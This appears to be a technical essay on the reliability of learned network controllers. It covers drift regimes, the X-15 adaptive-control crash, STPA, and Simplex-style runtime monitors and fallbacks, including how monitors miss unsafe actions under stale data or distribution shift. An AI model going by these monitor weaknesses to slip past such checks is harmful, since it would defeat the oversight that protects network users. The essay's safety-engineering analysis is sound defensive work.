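The history matters only through the estimate m. Adding m to the state restores the Markov property, because the next estimate depends only on the present one and tonight's demand. With m divided into ten intervals, the chain has 2 × 10 = 20 states, and a computer can solve it immediately. If concerts tend to come in series, the state must also include the season.

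In principle, a Markov model can include any learning controller if the controller's memory is added to the state. Let s be the state of the network, θ the controller's parameters and h everything else its training program stores, such as old readings it reuses for training. A program can use only what is in its memory, so θ and h contain everything from the controller's past that can affect what it does next. If s does the same for the network, the combination (s, θ, h) is a Markov chain.

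A Markov model that included the controller's learned parameters would have too many states to handle. A small neural network with 20 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output has 705 parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵, or about 10²¹², combinations. The cell-to-cell model of the feedwater controller would have needed 6.2 million states, which was already too many to handle comfortably.

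No one could measure the transition rates either. A controller that updates its parameters every second passes through at most 31.5 million settings in a year, so it visits almost none of the states. Engineers know part of how the state changes, because the training program determines the next parameters from the data, but they don't know how phones and neighbouring cells will respond to settings that the controller has never used. With a good simulator they can run individual histories, but finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours takes a lot of simulated hours.

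### A few drift regimes instead

A usable compromise is to group the conditions by how well the model performs in them. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, use a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) with a few drift regimes, ordered from normal to severely drifted. In a drifted regime, the live data have moved away from the data the model handles well, and more errors occur at the same reported risk.

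In this application, a model decides easy cases and sends risky ones to human reviewers. The Markov state is the current regime and the number of cases with the reviewers. Two or three regimes replace 10²¹² combinations of parameters, but this grouping is exact only if all the combinations in a regime have the same failure rate and the same chance of leaving it.

In a simulation of content moderation, ten items arrive per minute and five reviewers can together handle at most 7.5. Drift begins after 20 minutes on average and lasts 5, so the model is in drift 20% of the time, and its mistakes then carry twice the penalty for the same risk score. A policy that responds to queue length but assumes average reliability throughout has a severe error rate of 4.65%. A policy that also tracks whether the model is in drift sends more items to the reviewers during those periods and has a rate of 2.54%.

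The total cost, including labour and delay, fell by only 3.5% because the extra reviews lengthened the queue. The gain in accuracy is an upper estimate of what a real system would achieve, because the simulated policy is always given the correct regime. A real monitor has to infer the regime from data and will sometimes be late or wrong. The five-minute repair is also optimistic, since Wang and Rachev themselves say that the delay between detecting drift and installing a corrected model often ranges from hours to weeks.

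### Why a single MTBF misleads planners

Suppose a learned network controller fails 0.0001 times per hour in its normal regime and 0.01 times per hour in a drifted one. Normal periods last 950 hours on average and drifted periods 50 hours. The share of time in drift is then

(1/950) / (1/950 + 1/50) = 0.05.

Over a year, the failures divide as follows:

| Regime | Hours per year | Failures per hour | Failures per year |
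|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8,322 | 0.0001 | 0.83 |
| Drifted | 438 | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| Both | 8,760 | 0.000595 | 5.21 |

The average failure rate is about 0.0006 per hour, which gives an MTBF of about 1,700 hours. But 84% of the failures occur in the 5% of the time when the controller has drifted. The MTBF is 100 hours when the controller has drifted and 10,000 hours when it hasn't, so the average doesn't describe either regime.

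If failures occurred at a constant rate of 0.000595 per hour, the chance of another within a day of the last would be 1.4%. In the two-regime chain it is about 14%, because a failure is a strong sign that drift has begun. A planner who relies on the MTBF would therefore release the repair crew too early after a failure.

An engineer also can't tell from the MTBF which improvement to invest in. Halving the failure rate in the normal regime would reduce the yearly total only from 5.2 to 4.8, while halving the average length of a drifted period would reduce it to 3.1.

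For long-run capacity, though, an average can be enough. Wang and Rachev prove that reviewers can keep up if the average number of cases they must see per minute, weighted by the time spent in each regime, is below their capacity. If they must see 5 cases per minute in normal times and 9.5 during drift, the average in the simulated service would be 5.9, below their capacity of 7.5. The queue would still grow by 2 cases per minute during drift.

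### How drift begins and ends

The regime chain also assumes that drift begins at a constant rate, regardless of how long ago the model was last trained or what the controller does. It assumes that drift ends at a constant rate too, and that the system then returns to the same normal regime as before. Wang and Rachev acknowledge that they treat drift as external. They note that the reviewers' decisions could in reality serve as training data and so change how quickly the model recovers. A network controller can also cause drift by changing its own inputs.

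Sometimes drift begins at a time the operator chose. In *RANPILOT*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the configuration of a small 5G test network, built with two software-defined radios and ordinary phones, while trained models were running on it. One model predicted average throughput over the next two seconds so that a video player could adjust its picture quality. After the researchers added a cell, most traffic still resembled the training data, but about 8% did not. On that 8%, the prediction error rose above 10 Mbps and videos stalled.

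The researchers then measured how long each model took to get back to 95% of the best performance it could reach in the new network. They compared ordinary learning from live data with their own system, RANPilot:

| Model and change | Learning from live data | RANPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput predictor, new cell | 29 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Resource allocator, new cell | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
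| Resource allocator, new objective | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Anomaly detector, two radio units in one cell | 19.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Anomaly detector, two separate cells | 23.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The network carried traffic throughout these periods, so they are not outages in the usual sense, but the models performed badly. Without adaptation, the anomaly detector was right 30% of the time when two radio units shared a cell and 50% of the time when they had separate cells. With separate cells, more than half of its alarms were false because it classified ordinary interference from the new cell as an attack.

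RANPilot prepares the models before a planned network change. It takes recordings from the present network, emulates the change in software, and trains the models on the resulting artificial data. After the real change, it concentrates on the live readings that differ most from normal traffic. This only works if the change is known in advance, so Yu and colleagues leave unexpected events, such as a sudden crowd or a new source of interference, to other methods. The artificial data were also less realistic for a site that had never had coverage.

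These measurements could supply a recovery rate for a regime chain, but they also show that the recovery rate is not constant. The throughput predictor spent 25 of its 29 minutes of recovery collecting data before it could learn anything useful. A CTMC with an average recovery time of 29 minutes would predict that half of all drifted periods end within 20 minutes, when the real predictor was still collecting data. The CTMC would still give the right long-run share of time in drift, because that depends only on the average durations, but it would not correctly forecast whether the model will be ready again by a given minute.

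### When several controllers learn at once

A controller's environment includes the other controllers. If they learn too, each controller changes the others' environment as it learns, even when the traffic, phones and buildings stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

For example, two radio cells might cover the same street, where one is enough at night. Each has a controller that learns from the previous night. The controller switches its cell off if the neighbour was on, and keeps it on if the neighbour was off.

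| Tonight (A, B) | Tomorrow night (A, B) | Coverage tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | Off, off | None |
| Off, off | On, on | Double |
| On, off | On, off | Correct |
| Off, on | Off, on | Correct |

Either controller would be right from the second night onwards if its neighbour never changed. When the two run together and both cells start switched on, the street has no coverage every other night. Controller A's data from last night indicate that switching off is safe, but tonight it is not, and the only change is what B has learned.

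The four joint states form a Markov chain, as the table shows, but the chain has no single long-run availability because the street is covered either every night or every second night, depending on how the cells started. Wang and Rachev exclude this from their regime chain by assuming that every regime can eventually lead to every other one. Random timing would help. If each controller had only an even chance of learning on any given night, the pair would settle after two nights on average.

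Two hand-written rules of the same form would alternate in the same way, and an engineer could find the cycle by reading them. Learning makes this harder because the rules change, so a test of A with B is valid only until B's next update. Joint chains also grow quickly with the number of controllers. If drift in one controller can affect the others, ten controllers with two drift regimes each have 1,024 joint regimes.

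Yu and colleagues measured this effect in one direction. After their throughput predictor had adapted to the new cell, they changed the rule for handing phones from one cell to the next so that it considered load as well as signal strength. Videos stalled far more often than with a fully adapted predictor, and learning from live data again took 16 minutes of data collection before the predictor improved much. The new handover rule was hand-written and did not learn in response, so the experiment shows that a change in one controller can spoil another's model, but it doesn't show the full cycle. Cinemre and colleagues' learned xApps don't show it either, because their training ended before they were run together.

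### The X-15-3 crash

Aviation has a much older case of a controller that adapted in service. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 research flights between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft let the pilot select the control gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which set the gains automatically.

The air gets much thinner as a rocket plane climbs, so a gain that suits one altitude is wrong for another. The MH-96 was meant to keep the gain as high as the aircraft could tolerate. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, it watched its own output for swings at about half a cycle per second and calculated

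y = size of the swings − permitted size.

The X-15's adaptive controller raised the gain while there was no sign of instability and lowered it when the swings became too large. Pilots generally rated the aircraft as highly as the two with fixed gains, or higher. But the design kept the controller close to instability. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that the controller often produced oscillations in flight.

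On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 crashed and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
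|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 leaves its carrier aircraft with all systems normal. |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment in the wingtip starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits. |
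| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

An electrical fault in an experiment, not adaptation, started the accident. The managers had not required environmental tests for such equipment. Barshi and colleagues also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to warn the pilot that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. But the loads that destroyed the aircraft came from oscillations of the MH-96, which was known to be prone to them near its maximum gain. Adams would probably have prevented them by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control.

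A two-state Markov chain modeling the electrical disturbance would have returned to "up" eight seconds before Adams reported the spin and 44 seconds before the oscillations began. By then the danger lay in the aircraft's motion and the controller's gains, which the chain would not have included. Adding the gains would not have been hard. The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each of three axes, so ten levels per gain would have given 1,000 combinations, not counting speed and altitude.

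Analysts disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the accident. Dydek and colleagues modelled the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and concluded that the MH-96 could not adapt enough to recover. A modern adaptive controller did recover in their simulation, and they argue that with it every X-15 flight would have ended safely. However, they had no recordings from the flight, and their simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never came out of the spin, whereas the real one did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, later used reconstructed flight data and reached new conclusions about the controller's behaviour, with more emphasis on the power supply, the instruments and the pilot's displays.

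Engineers wrote the rule that adjusted the MH-96's gains, so the system is evidence about online adaptation, not about training. Interest in adaptive control continued after the crash. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system, planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15.

### Is an update a repair?

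Pan and colleagues propose a way to keep using the classical methods for systems that change themselves. Engineers would treat every update the system keeps as a repair with a version number. They would retest the affected parts, because the old evidence may no longer apply, and then compare the number of failures before and after the update.

This approach works well for a controller that engineers retrain periodically. The parameters are fixed between updates, so each version can have its own regime chain, and the update times are on record. A large fleet also has enough failures to compare versions. At the average rate in the example, 10,000 cells would have about 1,000 failures a week, while a single cell would have 0.1, too few to compare two weekly versions.

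The scheme fails when the controller adapts continuously. A controller that adjusts its parameters every 15 minutes produces 35,040 versions a year, each of which runs for only 15 minutes. Pan and colleagues also want people to confirm any consequential change a system makes to itself. An engineer can confirm one release a week, but hardly 96 updates a day.

The term "repair" is also too optimistic, because an update can leave a controller worse than before. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, list retraining on biased data and misaligned feedback among the ways learning itself can fail. The chain would therefore need another transition, from an update to a state worse than drift, and the probability of that transition is hard to estimate until it has happened a few times.

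Requalification can also cause failures, because the old version keeps running in the drifted regime until the new one passes. In the example, a day of tests adds about 24 × (0.01 − 0.0001) = 0.24 failures. If one update in 100 is bad and the tests catch every bad one, testing prevents more failures than it causes only if a bad update would lead to at least 24 failures. A bad update to a single cell is unlikely to cause that many. When an update goes to thousands of cells at once, both the extra failures during testing and the damage from a bad version multiply, but the operator can test one copy while the other cells keep running the old version.

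The rule by which a continuously adapting controller adapts, and the limits on that adaptation, may stay fixed. Engineers could give a version number to those instead, and test the controller at every setting within the limits. For the MH-96, they would have had to test three gains, each up to its maximum, including the region where oscillations were already known to occur. Nobody could test every permitted setting of 705 parameters, so the limits on such a controller would have to apply to its actions.

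## Which methods find or contain failures that no broken part explains?

To limit a learned controller's actions, engineers must identify which ones are dangerous, and in what circumstances, and then block them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to identify dangerous actions before deployment, and runtime assurance blocks them during operation. However, *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock, 2026) reviewed 95 papers and found it unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven systems.

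### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson developed STPA to cover accidents in which every component works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ship's movement disabled them, although no part of any car had broken. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

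The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. Its opposite is a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller acts on and what feedback it receives.
3. For each control action, describe the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
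4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

Broken parts come in at step 4, along with wrong feedback, design errors and missing requirements.

Suppose an energy-saving controller switches radio cells off and on, while a traffic-steering controller moves phones between the same cells. The loss to prevent is dropped calls. The hazard is that a phone has no active cell that can serve it, so the constraint is that every phone must always have one. In the control structure, both controllers act on the cells and read their load, but neither receives the other's plans. Leveson and Thomas note that such a structure lets controllers act quickly and independently, but they may act on wrong assumptions about what the other is doing.

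Step 3 uses four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The steering controller leaves phones in a cell that is about to switch off. |
| Given when harmful | The energy-saving controller switches off a cell while the neighbouring cells are full. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The energy-saving controller switches a cell back on ten minutes after a crowd has gathered. |
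| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The steering controller keeps sending phones to a cell that has filled up. |

The second row serves as the example for step 4. Cell A is crowded, so the steering controller moves most of A's phones to cell B. The load on A falls to 10%. The energy-saving controller treats the low load as low demand and switches A off. B is now full, and the steering controller can't send any phones back to A. The analyst can prevent this by adding a requirement that the steering controller report the phones it has moved away and that the energy-saving controller count them as demand for A.

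Step 4 also covers commands that have no effect. The energy-saving controller might order A back on and receive an acknowledgement even though A still carries no traffic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision software in network control loops, treats the acknowledgement and the later change in measured performance as separate milestones. A controller that waits only for the acknowledgement can't detect whether the service has recovered.

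### STPA compared with fault trees

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details of the comparisons.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three methods for identifying software safety requirements: fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences. Researchers trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in these methods and had them apply them. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees. STPA also took the longest, so the researchers judged the other two more efficient. They planned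 to repeat the experiment with industry experts, since 21 students are a small sample and may not work as professionals do.

STPA gives no probabilities. An analyst who has found the scenario with cells A and B can't tell from STPA whether to expect it weekly or once in a century. The omission is deliberate. The handbook argues that failure probabilities require random events and that software failures are not random. Butler and Finelli partly answer this by pointing out that inputs arrive at random, but estimating the resulting failure rate takes operating data or a simulation, and STPA includes neither.

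The results also depend on the analyst. An experienced analyst might think of phones that the steering controller had moved away, while a beginner might stop at "load sensor broken". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for STPA's last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

STPA is harder to apply to learned controllers. Analysts using it ask what information a controller needs about the system it controls, such as whether an aircraft has landed, and how that information could be wrong. In a hand-written program, they can look for a variable that records whether the aircraft has landed. A neural network may have no such variable, and its trained parameters don't show which situations it fails to distinguish.

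*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also covers development decisions and the finer functions of the machine-learning component. When the researchers compared their own method with ordinary STPA, ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA gave more complete results but took longer. An analyst using DeepSTPA could list "no concert nights in the training data" as a cause, but someone would have to run the trained controller to find out whether it really switches off the cell beside the stadium.

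### Searching for the worst cases

Running a learned controller on random inputs is an inefficient way to find its mistakes. Most conditions are easy, and in some, such as a complete loss of the connection, no controller could do well. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, therefore search for conditions with high regret, which they define as

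R(e) = J(best alternative; e) − J(learned controller; e).

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, and J is the performance under them. The regret is large only where a better result was possible, so it is small during a total outage, when both terms are low. The alternatives are mostly established hand-written controllers, which the researchers run under the same conditions.

The search covered three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park distributes jobs among servers. The search found conditions in which the controllers lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance. In one example, on a fast connection with occasional packet loss, Sage slowed down so sharply after each loss that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a hand-written controller.

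Retraining Sage on difficult conditions recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage perform worse in ordinary ones. Hè and colleagues instead compared Sage's actions with those of the better controller and derived simple rules from the differences. A rule might increase the sending rate a little when packet loss is unusually high and the delay is normal. Sage acts as before when no rule applies. The first set of rules removed 79 to 85% of the performance gap and also helped in difficult conditions that other search methods had found.

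These results come from emulation and simulation of internet and server controllers, so they don't give a failure rate for a mobile network. The search may also have missed cases worse than the one it found. A rule can't correct a mistake that is unlike any the search found.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Runtime assurance can also protect against mistakes that nobody has found, if a monitor can detect dangerous actions. The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three components: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running, so it suits software that changes often.

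*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The pilot of the X-15-3 also had a simpler mode, but nothing switched the adaptive controller off automatically.

For the energy-saving controller, the fallback could be a rule that keeps every cell on. The monitor must intervene while the fallback can still prevent the failure. Suppose the load on the neighbouring cells is rising by 5 percentage points a minute and a sleeping cell takes 4 minutes to wake. The load will rise by 20 points while the cell wakes, so the monitor must wake it by the time the neighbours reach 80%. At 95% it would be too late, even though no limit has been broken yet. Engineers have to work out a new switching rule for each system.

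Monitors can take their limits from earlier analysis. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes taking a monitor's thresholds from testing and its safety constraints from formal verification. Unsafe control actions from STPA could also supply limits, since a constraint such as "Do not switch off a cell while its neighbours are full" is already close to a monitoring rule.

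A monitor can cover too short a period. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing monitors for self-driving cars focus on immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. A manoeuvre can pass those checks and still leave the car unable to complete its route. Similarly, switching off a cell may be harmless for the next five minutes but leave too little capacity for the evening.

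Engineers traditionally verify the fallback controller before use, so it has to be simple enough to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace this prior verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

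Monitors also reject safe actions. Suppose the energy-saving controller makes four decisions an hour, one unsafe proposal occurs every 100 hours, and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the safe proposals. The monitor would then raise 0.04 false alarms an hour and 0.01 real ones. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the original Simplex design, in which the fallback stays in control permanently after it takes over. Under that design, the learned controller would run for 20 hours on average before the fallback replaced it. Phan and colleagues' version retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in control and switches back when this is safe.

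### A failure rate for the protected controller

Simplex makes a classical calculation possible again. Let u be the number of unsafe proposals per hour and c the share that the monitor catches. If the fallback always works, the failure rate is

u × (1 − c).

With u = 0.01 and c = 0.9999, the failure rate is 0.000001 per hour, or one failure in a million hours instead of one in a hundred.

With this calculation, each new model also needs less evidence. A week without a failure supported a rate no better than 0.018 per hour for a learned controller on its own. If the controller makes no unsafe proposals in that week, and the monitor catches 99.99% of unsafe proposals, the supported failure rate falls to 0.0000018 per hour. The operator could replace the model every week and keep the monitor, whose test results would accumulate.

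But the operator must now show that the monitor catches 99.99% of unsafe proposals. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 unsafe proposals without missing one. At 0.01 an hour, one cell would take about 342 years to produce that many. Engineers can generate unsafe proposals artificially, but the real ones may be harder to recognise. They also need another way to identify unsafe proposals, because the monitor's log won't contain the ones it missed.

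The catch rate may also vary. Suppose the monitor reads from a shared database that is out of date 1% of the time, and then catches only 90% of unsafe proposals. The failure rate becomes

0.01 × (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.000011 per hour,

eleven times the original figure. About 91% of the failures now occur in that 1% of the time.

This still assumes that old data cause errors only in the monitor. If the controller reads the same database and makes ten times as many unsafe proposals when the database is out of date, the failure rate rises to 0.0001 per hour, a hundred times the original. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes the monitor least reliable when the controller makes the most unsafe proposals. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses would also raise the original rate elevenfold, even with perfect data.

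*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a formula for the effect of changed conditions. The chance that the monitor misses a dangerous situation is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is a tolerance that the engineer chooses, n the number of examples used to calibrate the monitor, and TV the distance between calibration conditions and live ones, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With δ = 0.00005 and 20,000 examples, the limit is 0.0001, which corresponds to a catch rate of 99.99%. A distance of just 0.1 raises it to about 10%. The monitor may do better than this, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

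A monitor with incomplete information can still support a risk calculation that doesn't depend on the learned controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) adds a small risk for each check to the risk that the design-time safety argument is wrong. If each check carries a risk of one in 10 million and the monitor runs once a second, the risk from a day's checks is at most 0.0086, so even tiny risks add up quickly in a fast loop. A 0.001 risk that the safety argument is wrong brings the total to 0.0096. These limits hold for a class of controllers, so an update within that class doesn't invalidate them.

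### Why each controller's own monitor is not enough

Suppose cells X and Y each carry a load of 30%, and their neighbour Z carries 50%. One controller proposes switching off X, which would raise Z's load to 80%. Its monitor accepts because the limit is 90%. At the same moment, a second controller proposes switching off Y, and its monitor also calculates 80% and accepts. With both cells off, Z needs 110% of its capacity. Both monitors calculated correctly, so raising their catch rates would not have prevented the overload.

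A decision can also pass a check and become invalid before it takes effect. Belter and Głąbowski describe an energy controller that wants to switch off a carrier, a block of radio spectrum that a cell uses. The check succeeds because traffic is low, the remaining capacity is sufficient, and no other controller needs the carrier. Before the order takes effect, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity, so the decision is no longer valid. The delayed program in Amazon's outage similarly acted on a check that had been correct earlier.

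The risk grows with the delay. If relevant conditions change at random an average of six times an hour, the chance of a change is 0.17% within one second of the check and 9.5% within a minute.

One remedy is to divide the safety margin in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. If every component meets its contract, the whole system stays within its limits. Z is 40 points below its 90% limit, so each controller could receive 20. Neither could then switch off its cell, because that would add 30 points. This prevents the overload, but it also rules out the safe option of switching off only one cell.

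Belter and Głąbowski propose a shared layer between the controllers and the network that would decide case by case. Each decision would reach it as three items:

d = (a, α, δ),

where a is the action, α the assumptions that make it acceptable, and δ the resources and other controllers on which it depends. For the carrier, α might include "traffic below 20%". The layer would check the assumptions against the current state of the network and compare the decision with others that share its dependencies. It would then choose one of five responses:

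- accept the action;
- modify it, for example by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off;
- delay it until the conflict has passed;
- reject it;
- roll it back if the action has already taken effect.

The choice would depend on the controllers' priorities, the possible harm and how easily the network could undo the action. Switching a carrier back on is simple, but moving a service back to its old server may not be. This goes beyond the fixed priority rules for xApps because a change in the network can trigger a new check of a decision the layer has already accepted.

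A learned controller doesn't supply a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski would assemble one from the operator's rules, a record of network conditions at the time of the decision, explanations of which inputs mattered, and past results. If the list is incomplete, the layer could treat a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. Applied literally, this rule would cancel nearly every decision in a busy network, where the load changes every second. Someone would have to decide which changes matter, which requires much of the knowledge that was missing.

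The checks must also fit into the control loop:

time to decide + time to check + time to carry out ≤ time available.

If a control loop has a limit of 100 milliseconds, and the controller needs 60 to decide and the network needs 20 to carry out the order, 20 are left for checking. Belter and Głąbowski propose running only the essential checks in that time and running deeper analysis in parallel for use in later decisions.

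The proposal includes an illustrative scenario but no experimental test, so it is unknown how long the checks would take, how many controllers the layer could handle, or whether its list of assumptions would be complete enough to catch dangerous changes. The proposal also leaves open how to rank controllers whose goals are hard to compare and how to reverse actions that have no simple opposite.

### A trial over the air

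Much of the work on safe learning in radio networks builds limits into the controller instead of placing a monitor around it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes a study by Zangooei and colleagues that trained controllers with service promises as constraints and reported fewer violations during training. The survey also lists runtime shielding and fallback controllers as safety measures.

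*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of runtime assurance with real radio transmission. In this system, xApps submit targets, such as a certain speed for a user, to a single arbiter, which calculates a joint action. They can't give orders to the base station themselves. The joint action never exceeds the equipment's physical limits or breaks the operator's fixed rules. If the arbiter can't meet all the targets within those limits, it gives up the lower-priority ones first. Because one arbiter calculates the whole action, two separately accepted orders can't overload a cell as in the example with X and Y.

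The arbiter also has a sequence of fallbacks for when its calculation misses the deadline. It uses a verified standby action if one is ready. Otherwise it repeats its previous action after checking that this is still allowed, or uses a simple baseline action that meets the limits.

The trial used one indoor cell with four 5G devices, one of which had a guaranteed speed of 0.5 Mbps. Four scripted xApps sent targets that the researchers had corrupted to varying degrees. None of the arbiter's actions broke a physical limit or the speed guarantee. When the targets went straight to the base station, 69% of the actions respected the physical limits at the lowest level of corruption and 38% at the highest. A simpler safeguard trimmed each action to the physical limits, but 9.4% of the trimmed actions still broke the speed guarantee at the highest level of corruption.

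The arbiter typically needed 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of its 540 calculations (10.7%) missed the 100-millisecond deadline. Another 33 finished in time without a verified result. The system therefore relied on a fallback in 17% of decisions. In simulations with a one-second deadline, the share of decisions that used the full calculation fell from 100% with 5 users to 71% with 30, so a larger network would need fallbacks more often.

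At ten decisions a second, 540 decisions take less than a minute. By the same statistical rule as for the learned controller's test hours, zero violations in 540 decisions support a violation rate of at most 0.55% per decision, or up to 200 violations an hour. The deliberately bad targets made this test harder than normal service. The case for the system rests mainly on a mathematical proof.

The proof assumes that the arbiter has correct information about the state of the network and that at least one safe action always exists. In the simulations, Xia and colleagues excluded networks that physically couldn't deliver the guaranteed speeds. A live network can become unable to deliver them when a crowd gathers or a cell breaks down. In the radio trial, the arbiter converted speeds into resource blocks using a rate measured once beforehand. If reception worsened, a phone could receive its full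 number of blocks and still fall below 0.5 Mbps.

The radio trial used scripted xApps, although the researchers also connected language models to the system in simulation. It tested resource-block allocation but not power allocation, and its single cell could not be switched off. Xia and colleagues leave conflicts between rApps for future work, so the trial didn't cover the kind of energy-saving loop that Rakuten Mobile runs across Japan.

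## Where do the classical methods still apply, and what do standards ask for?

Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving loop runs on servers, links and power supplies that break down like any others. Operators can use a block diagram or fault tree to estimate this equipment's expected downtime from its repair records, whether or not the software running on it uses machine learning. They can then compare this downtime with the time lost to the software's harmful decisions to judge whether more spare servers are worth buying.

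Runtime assurance increases the need for classical reliability figures, because a monitor is useful only if the fallback controller works when needed. An idle fallback that fails once in 10,000 hours on average and is tested weekly is unavailable about 0.84% of the time. Engineers can calculate this as they would for an idle spare, without knowing anything about the neural network. To reduce it to 0.1%, they would have to test the fallback every 20 hours.

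Morozov and colleagues make a more general argument for simple methods in their review of industrial automation. They divide the error in a risk assessment into model error, which shrinks as the model becomes more detailed, and data error, which grows because a detailed model needs more inputs. Published failure rates are usually averages for a whole component, so a rate for "sensor failure" might not separate late readings from frozen ones. A fault tree that is wrong by a factor of 2 can therefore be a better guide than a perfect dynamic model whose inputs are wrong by a factor of 10. This argument applies only to failures that the tree contains, so it doesn't cover an unforeseen conflict between healthy xApps.

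### A reliability programme for AI

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues described how engineers could apply established reliability methods to AI systems. They want every reliability claim to have a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact version in service, and they want engineers to write these down before giving a system more autonomy.

For an energy-saving controller, a failure might be a phone getting less than 12 Mbps for more than ten seconds because a cell is off. The operating conditions might be suburban cells with load readings every 15 minutes and no stadium nearby. If one opens, the old evidence no longer supports the claim. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable behaviour as failure, so a controller fails if it switches off a cell it has no authority over, even if no call drops.

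They keep failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) but apply it at four levels: technical components, the operational loop, the conduct of the AI agent, and the network of agents and people around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong even though no component has failed in isolation.

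Each entry in the analysis links a failure mode to its causes, warning signs and controls. For drift, the causes include new users and new sensors. One warning sign is a rising error rate on sentinel cases, which are known cases that engineers run repeatedly. A suitable control is to handle doubtful cases conservatively, so the energy-saving controller would leave the cell on.

Three familiar terms need a new meaning. The last column applies them to a mobile network:

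| Term | Power supply | AI system | Energy-saving controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Heat, vibration | Disturbed inputs, unbalanced training data, failing tools | Sudden crowds, late readings |
| Repair | Replacing a part | Retraining, stricter limits on actions | A new model or a lower load limit |
| Exposure | Operating hours | Miles, task-hours, calls to tools | Decisions or cell-hours |

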